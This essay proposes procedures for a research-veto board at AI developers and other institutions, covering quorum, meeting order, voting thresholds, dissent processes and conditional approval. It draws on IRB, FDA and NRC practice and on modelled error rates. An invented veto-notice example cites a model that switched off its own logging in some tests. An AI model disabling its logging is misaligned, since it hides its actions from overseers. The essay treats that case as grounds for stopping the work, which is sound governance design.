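Members need the papers early enough to read them. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Full IRB Review* lets members see the whole file, including earlier correspondence about the project, at least seven days before a regular meeting, and the full agenda at least two days before. The proponent should also receive notice of the date and the reviewers' main questions, because a proponent who first hears a technical question at the meeting may have to guess at the answer.

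In its *Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* (2025), AAHRPP expects institutions to explain how they keep agendas short enough for members to discuss every item. A board with 18 items and three hours has ten minutes per item. A proposed veto should come first, before members start leaving for other appointments.

### Quorum and how a board loses it

Section 46.108(b) of the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires a majority of the IRB's members to be present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. The FDA has the same rule, according to UCSD's training slides, *Quorum* (2025).

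A board of ten therefore needs six members. Suppose exactly six attend and one withdraws because of a conflict of interest. Under Indiana University's *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings and Minutes* (2018), members who leave for a conflict or any other reason do not count towards the quorum, so the remaining five cannot act. UNMC's policy states that after a recusal "the quorum is decreased accordingly", which could mean either that only five people now count as present, which breaks the quorum, or that the board has nine members for this case and needs only five, which preserves it.

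The second reading is risky for a veto body. If six of the ten members had a conflict, the board would have four members for that case, and three would be a quorum. A drafter should choose the stricter rule, include a worked example and appoint enough alternates to make the rule practical. The board should check for a quorum after members declare their interests, and again for each item, because it can have a quorum for one project and not for the next.

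A board can also lose its quorum while most of its members are still in the room. If the only nonscientist leaves, AAHRPP's standard forbids any vote until the quorum is restored. UNMC suspends the meeting immediately and, if it cannot restore the quorum, moves the remaining reviews to the next available meeting. UNMC's main boards meet about once a month, so a new project could be delayed a month because one person left early. If the board was about to stop ongoing research, that research would continue for the month unless a provisional hold was in place. A staff member should track the quorum, as at UNMC, because the chair is busy running the discussion.

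UAMS's *Quorum* (2025) defines a nonscientist in two ways. For research that the FDA regulates, the person must have little or no scientific training. For other research, the person only needs a background that would incline them to view the work from outside any "biomedical or behavioral scientific discipline". A machine-learning engineer could meet the second definition, so an AI developer that copied it would need to exclude people who work in its own technical fields.

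The rules are looser about attendance by unaffiliated members. AAHRPP expects at least one to attend generally, and gives 10 meetings out of 12 as an example, so a contested case might come up at a meeting where none is present.

### From the summary to the motion

The chair opens each case by asking for conflicts of interest, before anyone describes the project.

The primary reviewer speaks next. At UNMC, the other assigned reviewers follow, usually including a nonscientist, and then the whole board joins in. *Technical specifications for ethics review of human stem cell research* recommends instead that the principal investigator present the proposal, though it also allows the reviewer to go first and the investigator to join for questions. Letting the reviewer go first seems better for a possible veto, because members hear an independent account of the evidence before the case for the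 project, and the proponent can still correct mistakes.

Questions to the proponent should be factual and cover what the team tested, what went wrong and what it would change. Talking to the invented researcher might have exposed the fraud in GAO's undercover test.

Some reviewers are reluctant to question a powerful colleague. *From anonymity to “open doors”* quotes someone from an IRB describing a scientist, new to the board, who was appalled by a colleague's protocol but unwilling to approach him about it. Another interviewee's board let members send questions through its staff and choose whether to reveal their names. A veto body could do the same, with the chair reading out the questions at the meeting. If an employee raised the concern, the body should question that employee too, separately if the employee wishes.

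The proponent, any conflicted members and the person who raised the concern then leave. *US FDA Advisory Panel Members' Assessment of Premarket Approval Process* surveyed members of panels that advise the FDA on medical devices, and 52 of 58 respondents thought a members-only session before the vote could help discussion. About 72 percent expected more honest opinions, but 26 percent worried about prolonging the process and 14 percent expected more pressure to agree with the majority. The survey did not test whether private sessions lead to better decisions.

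If a new factual question comes up while the board is deliberating in private, the chair should call the proponent back to answer it. Otherwise, the board may veto a project because of a misunderstanding that the proponent could have quickly cleared up.

The discussion ends with a motion. At UNMC, the primary reviewer recommends an action and another member seconds it. A motion to veto should name the activity that must stop, the ground for the veto in the charter, and what the proponent would have to show for the board to reconsider. A motion "that the project not proceed" leaves it unclear whether engineers may keep analysing data they already have. The staff member taking notes should read the motion back before anyone votes.

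### Emergency meetings and decisions by e-mail

A board that has to meet during a three-day hold cannot give seven days' notice. UNMC has a separate Rapid Response IRB, which meets on demand and gets its papers as soon as feasible. A nonscientist is always present. Indiana University also has a board that meets only when its chair calls it, and the chair can call additional meetings of the regular boards.

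A standing emergency board has fixed members, so nobody can choose them to suit the case. But they have little time to read, and a proponent in a hurry may prefer the board for that reason. An emergency meeting could therefore decide only whether to keep, narrow or lift the hold, and the full board would consider a veto after its members had read the file.

Remote attendance makes it easier to assemble a quorum. Indiana University counts members who attend by phone or video, while UNMC accepts only video and forbids absentee voting. Video lets the chair see who is taking part. A board that discusses hazardous findings may still need everyone in secure rooms.

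E-mail is quicker still, but under the Common Rule an IRB must conduct full reviews at "convened meetings" and approve research by a majority of the members present. This rule makes sense because, in an e-mail poll, five members might approve a project before the sixth points out a serious flaw, and some of the five may never reopen the file. Replies to the whole group also show members how others have voted.

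A board outside the Common Rule could reasonably use e-mail to set a date or extend a hold for a few days, but e-mail is a poor way to impose or lift a veto. Any one member should be able to demand a meeting instead of an e-mail decision, as members of animal-research committees can.

### What studies of meetings have found

In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues examined recordings of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels discussed informed consent in 102 of the reviews, and in 92 they raised questions about it or requested changes to it.

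They were less consistent about other criteria in the Common Rule. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which summarises the study, the boards did not compare risks with benefits in about half of the reviews. In 21 percent of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, they did not address ways to reduce the risk. Some protocols excluded groups of people without explaining why, and the boards did not discuss 60 percent of these exclusions.

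*Institutional Review Board Assessment* notes that a lack of discussion may simply mean that a project is straightforward, and a primary reviewer may have settled a point before the meeting. But the rule assigns the comparison of risks and benefits to the board, and members cannot easily disagree with a comparison that nobody states aloud. Lidz said in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* that the discussions were thoughtful and serious but "sometimes don't cover everything".

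Boards may concentrate on consent partly because members can edit the wording of a consent form. An AI developer's board could similarly spend far more time on the wording of a paper than on whether the experiment should have been run.

Another problem is that a few people may do most of the talking. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* attributes this to authority, expertise or personality, and warns that an attendance record does not show whether all the required perspectives were heard. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* analysed 658,954 words spoken by voting members at 49 meetings. After adjustment for other differences between members, biostatisticians spoke 373 more words than physicians, other non-physicians spoke 213 fewer than physicians, and women spoke 187 fewer than men.

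These panels advise a regulator on products, so an IRB or a company's board may behave differently. How long a member speaks also doesn't necessarily show how useful the contribution was. But the results give a chair good reason to notice who has not spoken. The same study found that members questioned speakers from the public at only 10 of the 49 meetings. If a board invites an outsider to explain a concern, it should set aside time on the agenda for questions.

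### Would another board decide the same way?

A proponent whose project is vetoed may suspect that a different board would have approved it. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that 61 of the papers it analysed (31 percent) looked at variation between review boards. It also cites several studies in which institutional review boards interpreted and applied the same guidelines differently.

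In GAO's undercover test, one IRB approved a fictitious study that another had reportedly voted to reject, but a single case cannot show how often IRBs disagree.

Rates of agreement can also mislead. If two boards each vetoed 5 percent of projects at random, they would both approve 90.25 percent (0.95 × 0.95) and both veto 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05), so they would agree in 90.5 percent of cases without exercising any judgement. Agreement means more if the test uses difficult cases, because boards will nearly always agree about harmless ones.

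An institution with several boards could give two of them the same ten difficult files each year, without telling either what the other decided. The institution should compare their reasons as well as their results. If both boards veto a project for unrelated reasons, they agree only on the result, and each may have missed what the other found.

### Ways to improve the discussion

Some boards ask members to write down their views before the meeting. UNMC expects members to submit written reviews as early as possible. The aim is to get each member's own judgement before the first speaker influences it. If five members each have a 70 percent chance of being right about a project, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If the other four follow the first speaker, the board will be right only 70 percent of the time.

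The gain would be smaller in practice because members' mistakes overlap. Members may also feel obliged to defend what they have written. A board can reduce that pressure by asking them for a provisional view, the main reason for it and the evidence that would change it.

Letting junior members speak first has a similar purpose. A new member may keep quiet after a department head has called a project safe. Junior members may not understand the technical evidence, so the primary reviewer should summarise the facts before they speak. The chair should speak last. The interview about the reluctant new scientist and the figures from FDA panels suggest that status and background affect who speaks up, but neither tested a change in speaking order.

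An assigned critic is a member whose job is to argue against the primary reviewer's recommendation. This guarantees that somebody looks for the opposite case, even if everyone likes the project. But colleagues may discount objections from someone who is only playing a part, and the critic may not try hard. The role is more useful if the critic gets the file as early as the primary reviewer and looks for missing evidence. The case for a critic, like the case for the speaking order, is based on reasoning. Lidz and colleagues recorded ordinary meetings, so their recordings cannot show whether a critic would help.

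The case for a checklist of approval criteria is stronger, because the recordings show gaps that a list could fill. UNMC includes the criteria in the agenda or, for in-person meetings, prints them on placemats. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes a system at Mahidol University in Thailand in which every member receives a checklist of critical issues and two or three primary reviewers use a longer one. Lidz suggested that staff could check some matters, such as privacy protections, against a carefully designed list, leaving the board more time for safety and risk.

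This shows that checklists are practical, but not that they prevent bad decisions. A member can tick "risks are reasonable" without thinking about the risks. The form should therefore require a sentence of explanation for the few criteria that need judgement, and the chair should ask about each of them before calling for a motion. To help boards learn from their own meetings, *Institutional Review Board Assessment* suggests reviewing minutes or recordings and regularly asking members whether they feel their colleagues hear their views.

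### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

UNMC invites board members to add written comments or a minority opinion to the minutes whenever a vote is not unanimous. This option is not open to employees outside the board who think it has made a dangerous mistake. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's nuclear power plants, has a formal process for such disagreements among its own staff.

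An NRC employee or contractor who disagrees with an established technical, legal or policy position can file a "differing professional opinion". A separate "non-concurrence" process covers documents still in draft. The directive on differing opinions, NRC (2023), bars commissioners and certain appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs from filing a differing opinion. Wholly anonymous filings go elsewhere, but an employee who wants confidentiality can file through a manager willing to act as a surrogate.

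The filer describes the agency's position, the objection to it, the likely consequences if the agency does not change course, and possible alternatives. The filer also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and may nominate reviewers. The 2023 directive set these goals:

| Step | Who is responsible | Goal (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme's manager and the director of enforcement | 10 |
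| Attempt at an informal settlement | The manager, the filer and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | The same people and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Review and report | The panel | 75 |
| Decision | Normally the head of the office or region where the disputed document originated | 30 |
| Total | | 135 |

The panel normally has three members, including one from the filer's list of candidates if the filer provides a list. The chair cannot be the filer's immediate supervisor or that person's supervisor. As far as possible, the panel should also exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel first tries to agree with the filer on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to replace the filer's question with an easier one. The panel cannot consider the filer's qualifications or motives.

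The panel's report does not bind the decision-maker, who must explain the decision in writing. This is the weakest part of the design, because the decision-maker usually runs the office whose work is in dispute. An employee can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The filer must carry out assigned tasks under the final decision even if they still disagree. The agency keeps the filing, the report and the decision in a numbered case file, and the filer may ask the agency to consider making the file public.

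Panels have sometimes agreed with dissenters who thought the agency was too lax or too strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a case of each. One panel upheld a complaint that the agency had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia nuclear plant. The other found that the agency had no justification for citing violations at the Cooper plant in Nebraska.

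Few people use the process. NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004 and 24 decisions. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey left out filers who had quit, who may have been the least satisfied. In a wider staff survey, 18 percent worried that using the process could affect their careers, and another 46 percent were unsure.

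A later NRC study, released with the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found no conclusive evidence that reprisals were pervasive, but found that the perception of reprisals might discourage staff from speaking up. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, interpreted the same study more harshly. He pointed to a 2015 survey in which only 68 percent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. He also reported that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of filers had experienced negative consequences, but acknowledged that only one person might have answered.

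Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two dissent processes in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*. People who had filed dissents mostly doubted the processes were effective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about inefficiency. Harrison recommended keeping the processes equally open to staff but spending less time on minor or repeated issues.

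Delay can make a dissent pointless. *NRC’s Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona that lost one of its two emergency diesel generators in an explosion. Its licence allowed it to run that way for ten days, and the NRC approved requests to extend this to 21 and then 62 days. Agency staff filed differing opinions against the approvals. A review that took 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, would end some four months after the 62 days ran out.

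Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC cut its target for differing opinions to between 11 and 21 business days. The agency now ranks each issue by safety significance, checks whether it has already dealt with it, and has the assigned staff work only on that issue until they finish. Two pilots took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, which had historically taken 59 days. The pilots show that the agency can move faster, but they don't show whether its reviews are as thorough as before. The initial ranking also matters more now, because the agency uses it to decide, before anyone has fully examined a dissent, how much effort to put into it.

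A veto body could borrow the nominated reviewer and the agreed summary of issues when an employee disputes an approval. People who took no part in the original decision should rank the urgency of the dissent and review it. They should also decide on the first day whether a provisional hold is needed, since the research might otherwise finish before the review does.

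## Voting rules

The rule for counting votes can decide a close case. Under section 46.108(b) of the Common Rule (eCFR), an IRB approves research only if a majority of the members present vote for it. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

Suppose nine members attend. Four vote to approve a project, three vote to disapprove it and two abstain.

| Rule in the charter | Votes needed | Result |
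|---|---|---|
| A majority of those present must approve | 5 to approve | The project may not start |
| A majority of those present must veto | 5 to veto | The project goes ahead |
| The larger side wins and abstentions don't count | More for than against | The project goes ahead |
| Approval and disapproval each need a majority of those present | 5 either way | No decision |

The first two rules place the burden of proof on different sides. Undecided members count against the proponent if approval needs a majority, and in the proponent's favour if a veto needs one. Members may not realise this, so the chair should explain the effect of an abstention before the vote.

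Some boards use the rule in the last row. Brigham Young University's *Review Outcomes*, for example, allows disapproval only by majority vote at a convened meeting. A 4–3–2 ballot there would neither approve nor disapprove the project. The research could not start, but the investigator might get neither written reasons nor a chance to respond, because the Common Rule guarantees these only after a disapproval. A charter can close this gap by treating a project as vetoed, and requiring reasons, if it fails to win approval at two successive meetings.

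An abstention is different from a recusal. *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), written jointly by FDA and HHS, tells boards not to record a recusal as an abstention. If the two abstaining members had instead withdrawn over a conflict of interest, only seven would count as present. Four votes would then be a majority, and the project would pass if seven were still enough for a quorum.

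In expedited review under section 46.110, a single reviewer can approve low-risk work without the usual majority vote but cannot refuse it. According to HHS, a reviewer with doubts can ask for clarifications or send the project to the full board. This makes sense because a mistaken approval should do little harm when the risk is minimal. It depends on the reviewer classifying the risk correctly, so an AI developer that copies this arrangement should have someone check a sample of the classifications.

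### How many votes should stop a project

A committee can set its approval threshold above or below a majority. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modeled how this choice affects the committee's mistakes. In their model, each of n members judges every project and votes yes or no, and the committee accepts a project if at least k members approve. Members share the same aims but make mistakes. When k is higher, the committee accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

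For a veto it is easier to count the votes to stop. If v such votes are enough, then k = n − v + 1, so on a board of seven, letting any two members stop a project is the same as requiring six approvals. If each member independently votes to stop with probability s, the chance of a veto is:

P = Σ C(n, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(n − j), summed from j = v to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n.

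Suppose, with invented figures, that each of a board's seven members independently has a 10 percent chance of voting to stop an acceptable project. The chance that nobody votes to stop it is 0.9^7, or 48 percent, and the chance that exactly one member does is 7 × 0.1 × 0.9^6, or 37 percent. If two votes are needed to stop a project, the board wrongly stops the remaining 15 percent of acceptable projects.

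The last two columns of the table show the expected loss per 100 projects if 5 percent of projects are dangerous, counting each false stop as one unit.

| Votes needed to stop | False stops | Missed dangers | Loss if a missed danger costs 20 | Loss if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.02% | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.4% | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.9 | 63.3 |
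| 5 | 0.02% | 35% | 35.3 | 176 |

If one vote is enough to stop a project, the board stops more than half of all acceptable projects, an example of the unilateralist's curse. The best threshold is three votes if failing to stop a dangerous project is 20 times as bad as stopping an acceptable one, and two votes if it is 100 times as bad.

Each vote is evidence of whether a project is dangerous. A member is seven times as likely to vote to stop a dangerous project as an acceptable one (0.7 against 0.1), and a third as likely to approve it (0.3 against 0.9). Changing one vote from approve to stop therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 21. If 5 percent of all projects are dangerous, the probability that a given project is dangerous is about 0.05 percent with one vote to stop, 1 percent with two, 18 percent with three and 82 percent with four.

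The break-even formula for the standard of proof tells the board to veto research when the probability p that it is dangerous exceeds C / (C + H). If H is 100 times C, the threshold is 0.99 percent. Two votes to stop put the probability at 1.05 percent, so two are enough for a veto. If H is 20 times C, the threshold is 4.8 percent, and a veto takes three votes.

Nobody will know precisely how much worse a missed danger is than a false stop, but the best threshold changes slowly with the estimate. With the same figures, three votes is the best threshold if a missed danger is between about 4.5 and 94 times as bad as a false stop. A simple majority of four is best only if a missed danger is less than 4.5 times as bad, and few people would say that of research on pathogens. The best threshold also depends on the share of projects that are dangerous. If that share were 1 percent instead of 5,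 three votes would be best for ratios between about 23 and 490, and a majority for ratios from about 1 to 23.

Sah and Stiglitz show that majority rule is best in the special case where members are equally likely to reject a good project and to accept a bad one, and where accepting a project at random would on average neither gain nor lose anything. If the projects are worse on average, approval should require more votes. A board that sees only projects flagged by a screening test should therefore need fewer votes to stop one than a board that sees every project.

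A drafter also has to revisit the threshold when the board changes size. If the board of seven grew to 14 and kept its two-vote rule, false stops would rise from 15 to 42 percent, because more members could mistakenly vote to stop. With a cost ratio of 100, the best threshold for 14 members would be five votes, giving about 0.9 percent false stops and 0.2 percent missed dangers.

The model assumes that members vote yes or no without discussion, and that they vote the same way whatever the threshold is. In practice, members may hesitate to vote to stop a project if they know that one vote is enough, and may vote to stop it on a slight doubt if they know that five are needed. The percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

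### When members copy each other

The largest gains in the table come from assuming that members make mistakes independently. If all seven instead copy the primary reviewer, either everyone votes to stop or nobody does. Every threshold from one vote to seven then gives the same error rates as a single reviewer, with 10 percent false stops and 30 percent missed dangers.

If members copied the reviewer in even one case in ten and voted independently in the rest, the share of dangers missed under the two-vote rule would rise from 0.4 to 3.3 percent. Changing the threshold cannot remove that extra risk, because the errors in the copied cases are the same under every threshold.

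Ordinary review procedures can lead members to copy a reviewer's judgment. Under Mid Michigan College's *Policies & Procedures*, assigned reviewers lead the discussion and the other members read only summary information, though they can ask for the full file. This saves time, but members who know only the reviewer's summary will tend to share the reviewer's mistakes. A second reviewer who reads the whole file separately would probably help more than two extra members who read only the summary.

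Voting one at a time can also make members less independent. The panels that advise the FDA on drugs and devices used to vote this way, with each member announcing and explaining a vote before the next member's turn. In 2007 the FDA began moving them to simultaneous voting. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate that about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes disagreed with it, and that about 9 percent of the sequential votes were cast against the member's own assessment for this reason.

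Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* describes a larger study by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the change to simultaneous voting, the share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45 to 26 percent. Discussions also covered a wider range of topics, members directed more of their questions to each other, and speaking time became more equal. When the analysis accounted for the wider discussion, the remaining direct effect of the voting method on unanimity was less than half as large and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The likely explanation is that members who must vote without seeing how others vote have more reason to ask them questions beforehand.

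The study also looked at what happened to the drugs that the panels recommended and the FDA approved:

| Later event | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| New boxed warning, among drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, among drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

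A boxed warning is the FDA's most prominent label for serious side effects. The panels recommended 72 percent of drugs after the change and 67 percent before it, so they had not simply become stricter. However, the later drugs had been on the market for less time, so problems had less time to appear. After the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. The study compares two periods and is not an experiment, but its main results on discussion and unanimity held when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the change. It is still better evidence than exists for most choices in this field, and simultaneous voting adds almost no burden.

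Simultaneous voting does not remove every effect of order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined contested votes by the FDA's panel on circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to vote in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Simple copying would not explain this, because late speakers who copied would join the majority. But the result suggests that speaking order matters, so a chair should change it from case to case.

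### Comparing the decision rules

A board can decide by majority, supermajority or consensus. An institution can also leave the decision to one accountable officer, or require two bodies to agree. The next table applies the same invented error rates to each arrangement, assuming seven-member boards and no abstentions.

| Who must agree | False stops | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, to approve | 0.3% | 12.6% |
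| Two-thirds, to approve | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Everyone, to approve | 52% | 0.02% |
| Two-thirds, to veto | 0.02% | 35% |
| Everyone, to veto | Almost none | 92% |
| One officer, either way | 10% | 30% |
| Two boards, each by majority, to approve | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Requiring more members to agree is cautious only if the requirement applies to approving research. A charter that requires "a two-thirds majority for all major decisions" makes it harder to approve research, but also harder to stop research that is already running.

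Institutional review boards approve research by **majority vote**, and animal committees suspend it the same way. Members understand the rule, it usually produces a decision, and a small group can't hold up a project. It suits boards for which wrongly blocking research and wrongly allowing it are about equally harmful.

**Supermajority.** UNMC requires two-thirds of the members who make up the quorum to vote for a motion, unless its policy specifies otherwise. Requiring a supermajority for approval lets a substantial minority block a project, but not one person alone, and it has the most even balance of errors of the rules in the table. UNMC's chair normally abstains but appears to count towards the quorum, which raises the share of votes needed from the other members. With nine present, including the chair, a motion needs six votes from the other eight, or 75 percent. If no motion passes,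 the board tables the project and can refer it to a subcommittee. A new project then has to wait, but a running study may continue if the failed motion was to suspend it.

**Consensus.** Data monitoring committees commonly try to agree without a formal vote. The majority then has to answer the last objection instead of outvoting it, which is valuable if one member has noticed something the others missed. But the last objector may give in because the others want to end the meeting, and the record will still show agreement. Strictly requiring consensus for approval also gives every member a veto. A better rule is to set a time limit for reaching agreement and then hold a vote. Members of expert panels seem to value a formal vote. *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, surveyed 30 of them, and 87 percent gave voting the highest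 score for importance.

A single accountable officer, such as the University of Maryland official who can halt animal research, can act within minutes and cannot blame the group for a bad decision. In the table, though, an officer who is no better than an ordinary member performs exactly like a board whose members all copy one reviewer. One officer is also easier to pressure than a board of seven. These are good reasons to let an officer order a provisional hold but leave the veto to a board.

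A mixed rule gives one member of the board special authority. Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, written with the consulting firm Accenture, mentions that some members could have an overriding negative vote. An AI developer might give this power to its biosecurity specialist. If the specialist made mistakes as often as everyone else, adding this power to a majority rule would produce about 10 percent false stops and 8 percent missed dangers, both higher than if any three members could stop a project. The power makes sense only for someone who is much better than the others at recognising a particular danger, and only for projects that involve that danger.

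**Some voting rules require two bodies to agree.** The Common Rule uses this arrangement when an institution's officials review research that its IRB has approved. The second body needs to review only the projects that the first has passed, which saves work, but Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential review takes longer than simultaneous review.

Combining the two boards would make decisions more accurate. A single board of 14 that stopped a project on six votes would have about 0.1 percent false stops and 0.8 percent missed dangers, compared with 0.5 and 1.6 percent for two boards of seven. Separate boards do worse because their combined result doesn't reflect how close each vote was. A project that passes both by four votes to three has six members against it, and the single board would stop it. The best reason to have two boards is therefore that they face different pressures. An executive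 who can influence an internal board may have no power over an external one.

Requiring approval from only one of several bodies is dangerous. An institution can create this arrangement by accident if it lets a proponent refused by one board apply to another. Under the three-vote rule, two boards of seven would together miss about 5.7 percent of dangerous projects, compared with 2.9 percent for a single board. The charter should require proponents to disclose earlier refusals, and should send a resubmitted project back to the board that refused it.

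### Ties, proxies and secret ballots

If approval needs a majority of those present, a tie needs no special rule, because four votes out of eight are not a majority and the project does not start. At UNMC the chair votes to break ties, but this cannot pass a motion that needs two-thirds, since changing 4–4 to 5–4 still leaves it one vote short. A casting vote matters more under a simple majority, where it lets the person who ran the discussion decide the outcome.

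Ties are a greater problem when the board votes on whether to stop research already under way, because a tied motion to veto fails and the research continues. If a provisional hold is in force, the charter could extend it for a few days after a tie and require a second vote with enough alternates to make the number of voters odd.

FDA and HHS do not allow an absent IRB member to vote by e-mail before the meeting or to send a colleague to vote in their place. Members present may consider an absent member's written opinion, but it does not count as a vote or towards the quorum. A proxy voter might not have read the file, and a member who votes in advance cannot respond to what the proponent says at the meeting. A manager who wanted a particular result could collect proxies from members who had stopped paying attention. An alternate whom the institution appointed in advance differs from a proxy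 because they take part in the whole review and vote on their own judgement.

Secret ballots protect members from retaliation, a serious concern when members of a company board report to the executives who want the project. But they also make it impossible to ask someone to explain a vote, or to notice that a member always votes for one department's projects. FDA says in *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) that secret ballots are generally not appropriate for its panels because each expert's opinion should be identifiable. It recommends that members vote at the same time, for example by raising hands, holding up cards or writing on ballots, and that someone then read out the names and votes. Nobody should discuss the question during the vote, but members may explain their votes afterwards.

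Those panels advise a public agency and are made up mostly of outsiders. An internal board could use the same method but keep the names within the board. Members would write their votes on signed ballots, hand them in at the same time and hear the chair read them out, while managers and the proponent would learn only the totals. Federal rules require IRB minutes to give the numbers for, against and abstaining, but not the names. On a small board, withholding names protects members only when they disagree, since a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted.

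The FDA advises against wording voting questions in a leading way or with double negatives. A motion "not to lift the hold" could easily lead a tired member to vote for the opposite of what they want.

### Conditional approval

Members often want to approve a project if the proponent changes something. Under HHS guidance, an IRB may approve research with conditions only if it could make every required finding assuming the investigator will meet those conditions. The conditions can be specified changes, confirmation of something the board has assumed, or additional documents. The chair or another qualified person may then check that the investigator has complied, without a second meeting.

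If the board needs an answer before it can judge the risk, it must defer the project or disapprove it. HHS gives the example of a study that might be dangerous for people who have recently taken aspirin, because of the risk of bleeding. If the board asks whether the study will exclude those people, it can't judge the risk until the investigator answers. It could instead approve the study on condition that the investigator exclude them. HHS also expects boards to wait if they ask an investigator to justify using a placebo in place of an available treatment for a serious condition, or to revise the hypothesis and redesign the study.

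An AI developer's board can apply the same test. "Remove these 40 files from the training data and send the office the new file list" is a proper condition because a staff member can check it in an hour. "Explain how you will prevent the model from helping people to make pathogens" is not a proper condition, because the person checking the answer would have to judge whether it is adequate, and that decision belongs to the board.

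When a vote is close, members who would have voted to stop a project may accept a vague condition as a compromise, and the proponent then needs to satisfy only the chair. To prevent this, the board should vote on the exact text of each condition and name the person who will check it. If that person has to judge whether the proponent's response is good enough, the project should go back to the full board.

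UNMC also lets its board divide a project, approving the parts that meet its criteria and tabling or disapproving the rest. A developer's board could allow a team to train a model but veto the publication of its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it. Dividing a project lets acceptable work continue when one part is dangerous, but this works only if the parts are separate. Before dividing a project, the board should ask whether the approved part would still be acceptable if someone stole its results or the team ignored the veto on the rest.

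## After the vote: notice, appeal, override and lifting the veto

Section 46.109(d) of the Common Rule (eCFR) requires an IRB to tell the investigator and the institution in writing whether it has approved a project, refused it or required changes. If the board refuses, it must give its reasons and let the investigator respond in person or in writing. In 2020, Google refused to give Timnit Gebru a copy of the objections to her paper, which a rule like this would have forbidden.

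The rule sets no deadline for the notice and does not require the board to say what would change its mind. Institutions fill some of these gaps. Florida State University gives its IRB staff 10 business days to send out results. Woman's Hospital (2026) lists the materials its board reviewed, so an investigator can see whether members relied on an outdated plan.

A veto notice has to cover five points. The table gives invented wording for a training run.

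| Point | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | "Work on model B" | Training of model B and of any copy of it; the team may still analyse existing logs |
| From when | "Immediately" | From 18:00 on 3 March, after engineers save a checkpoint |
| Why | "Safety concerns" | The model switched off its own logging in 11 of 300 tests, which is ground 2 in the charter |
| What would change the decision | "Adequate safeguards" | No more than two such results in 1,000 new tests, run by staff outside the team |
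| How to respond | "Contact the board" | In writing to the secretary by 17 March, or in person at the meeting on 24 March |

Ten business days is too long if the work is already running. The chair should telephone the proponent straight after the vote and send the written notice within a day or two.

The board should also send the notice directly to anyone else who could continue the work, such as a partner laboratory or the staff who allocate computing power, because proponents may soften bad news when they pass it on. In a 2015 internal analysis, the FDA found that companies announcing that it had not approved their drugs left out 85 percent of its concerns about safety and efficacy (cited in Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*).

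### The clinical hold, step by step

A clinical hold is an FDA order to a trial's sponsor to delay a study or suspend one already under way. The procedure for stopping and restarting research this way is unusually well documented. Section 312.42 of the federal drug regulations (reproduced on eCFR) sets out the main steps, and the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for staff at its drug centre, adds detail.

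A sponsor that wants to test an unapproved drug in people files an investigational new drug application, or IND. The application takes effect after 30 days, without explicit FDA approval, unless the agency imposes a hold.

There are five grounds for holding an early (phase 1) trial:

- The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk.
- The investigators are not qualified.
- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
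- The application contains too little information to assess the risks.
- The trial is for a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

In later trials, the FDA can also act if the plan clearly cannot meet its stated objectives. The missing-information ground is especially useful to copy because it lets the agency stop a trial without first showing that the drug is dangerous. Some problems are easy to fix. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of a trial that would dose everyone at once with a product likely to cause unpredictable acute reactions. The sponsor could fix this by staggering the doses.

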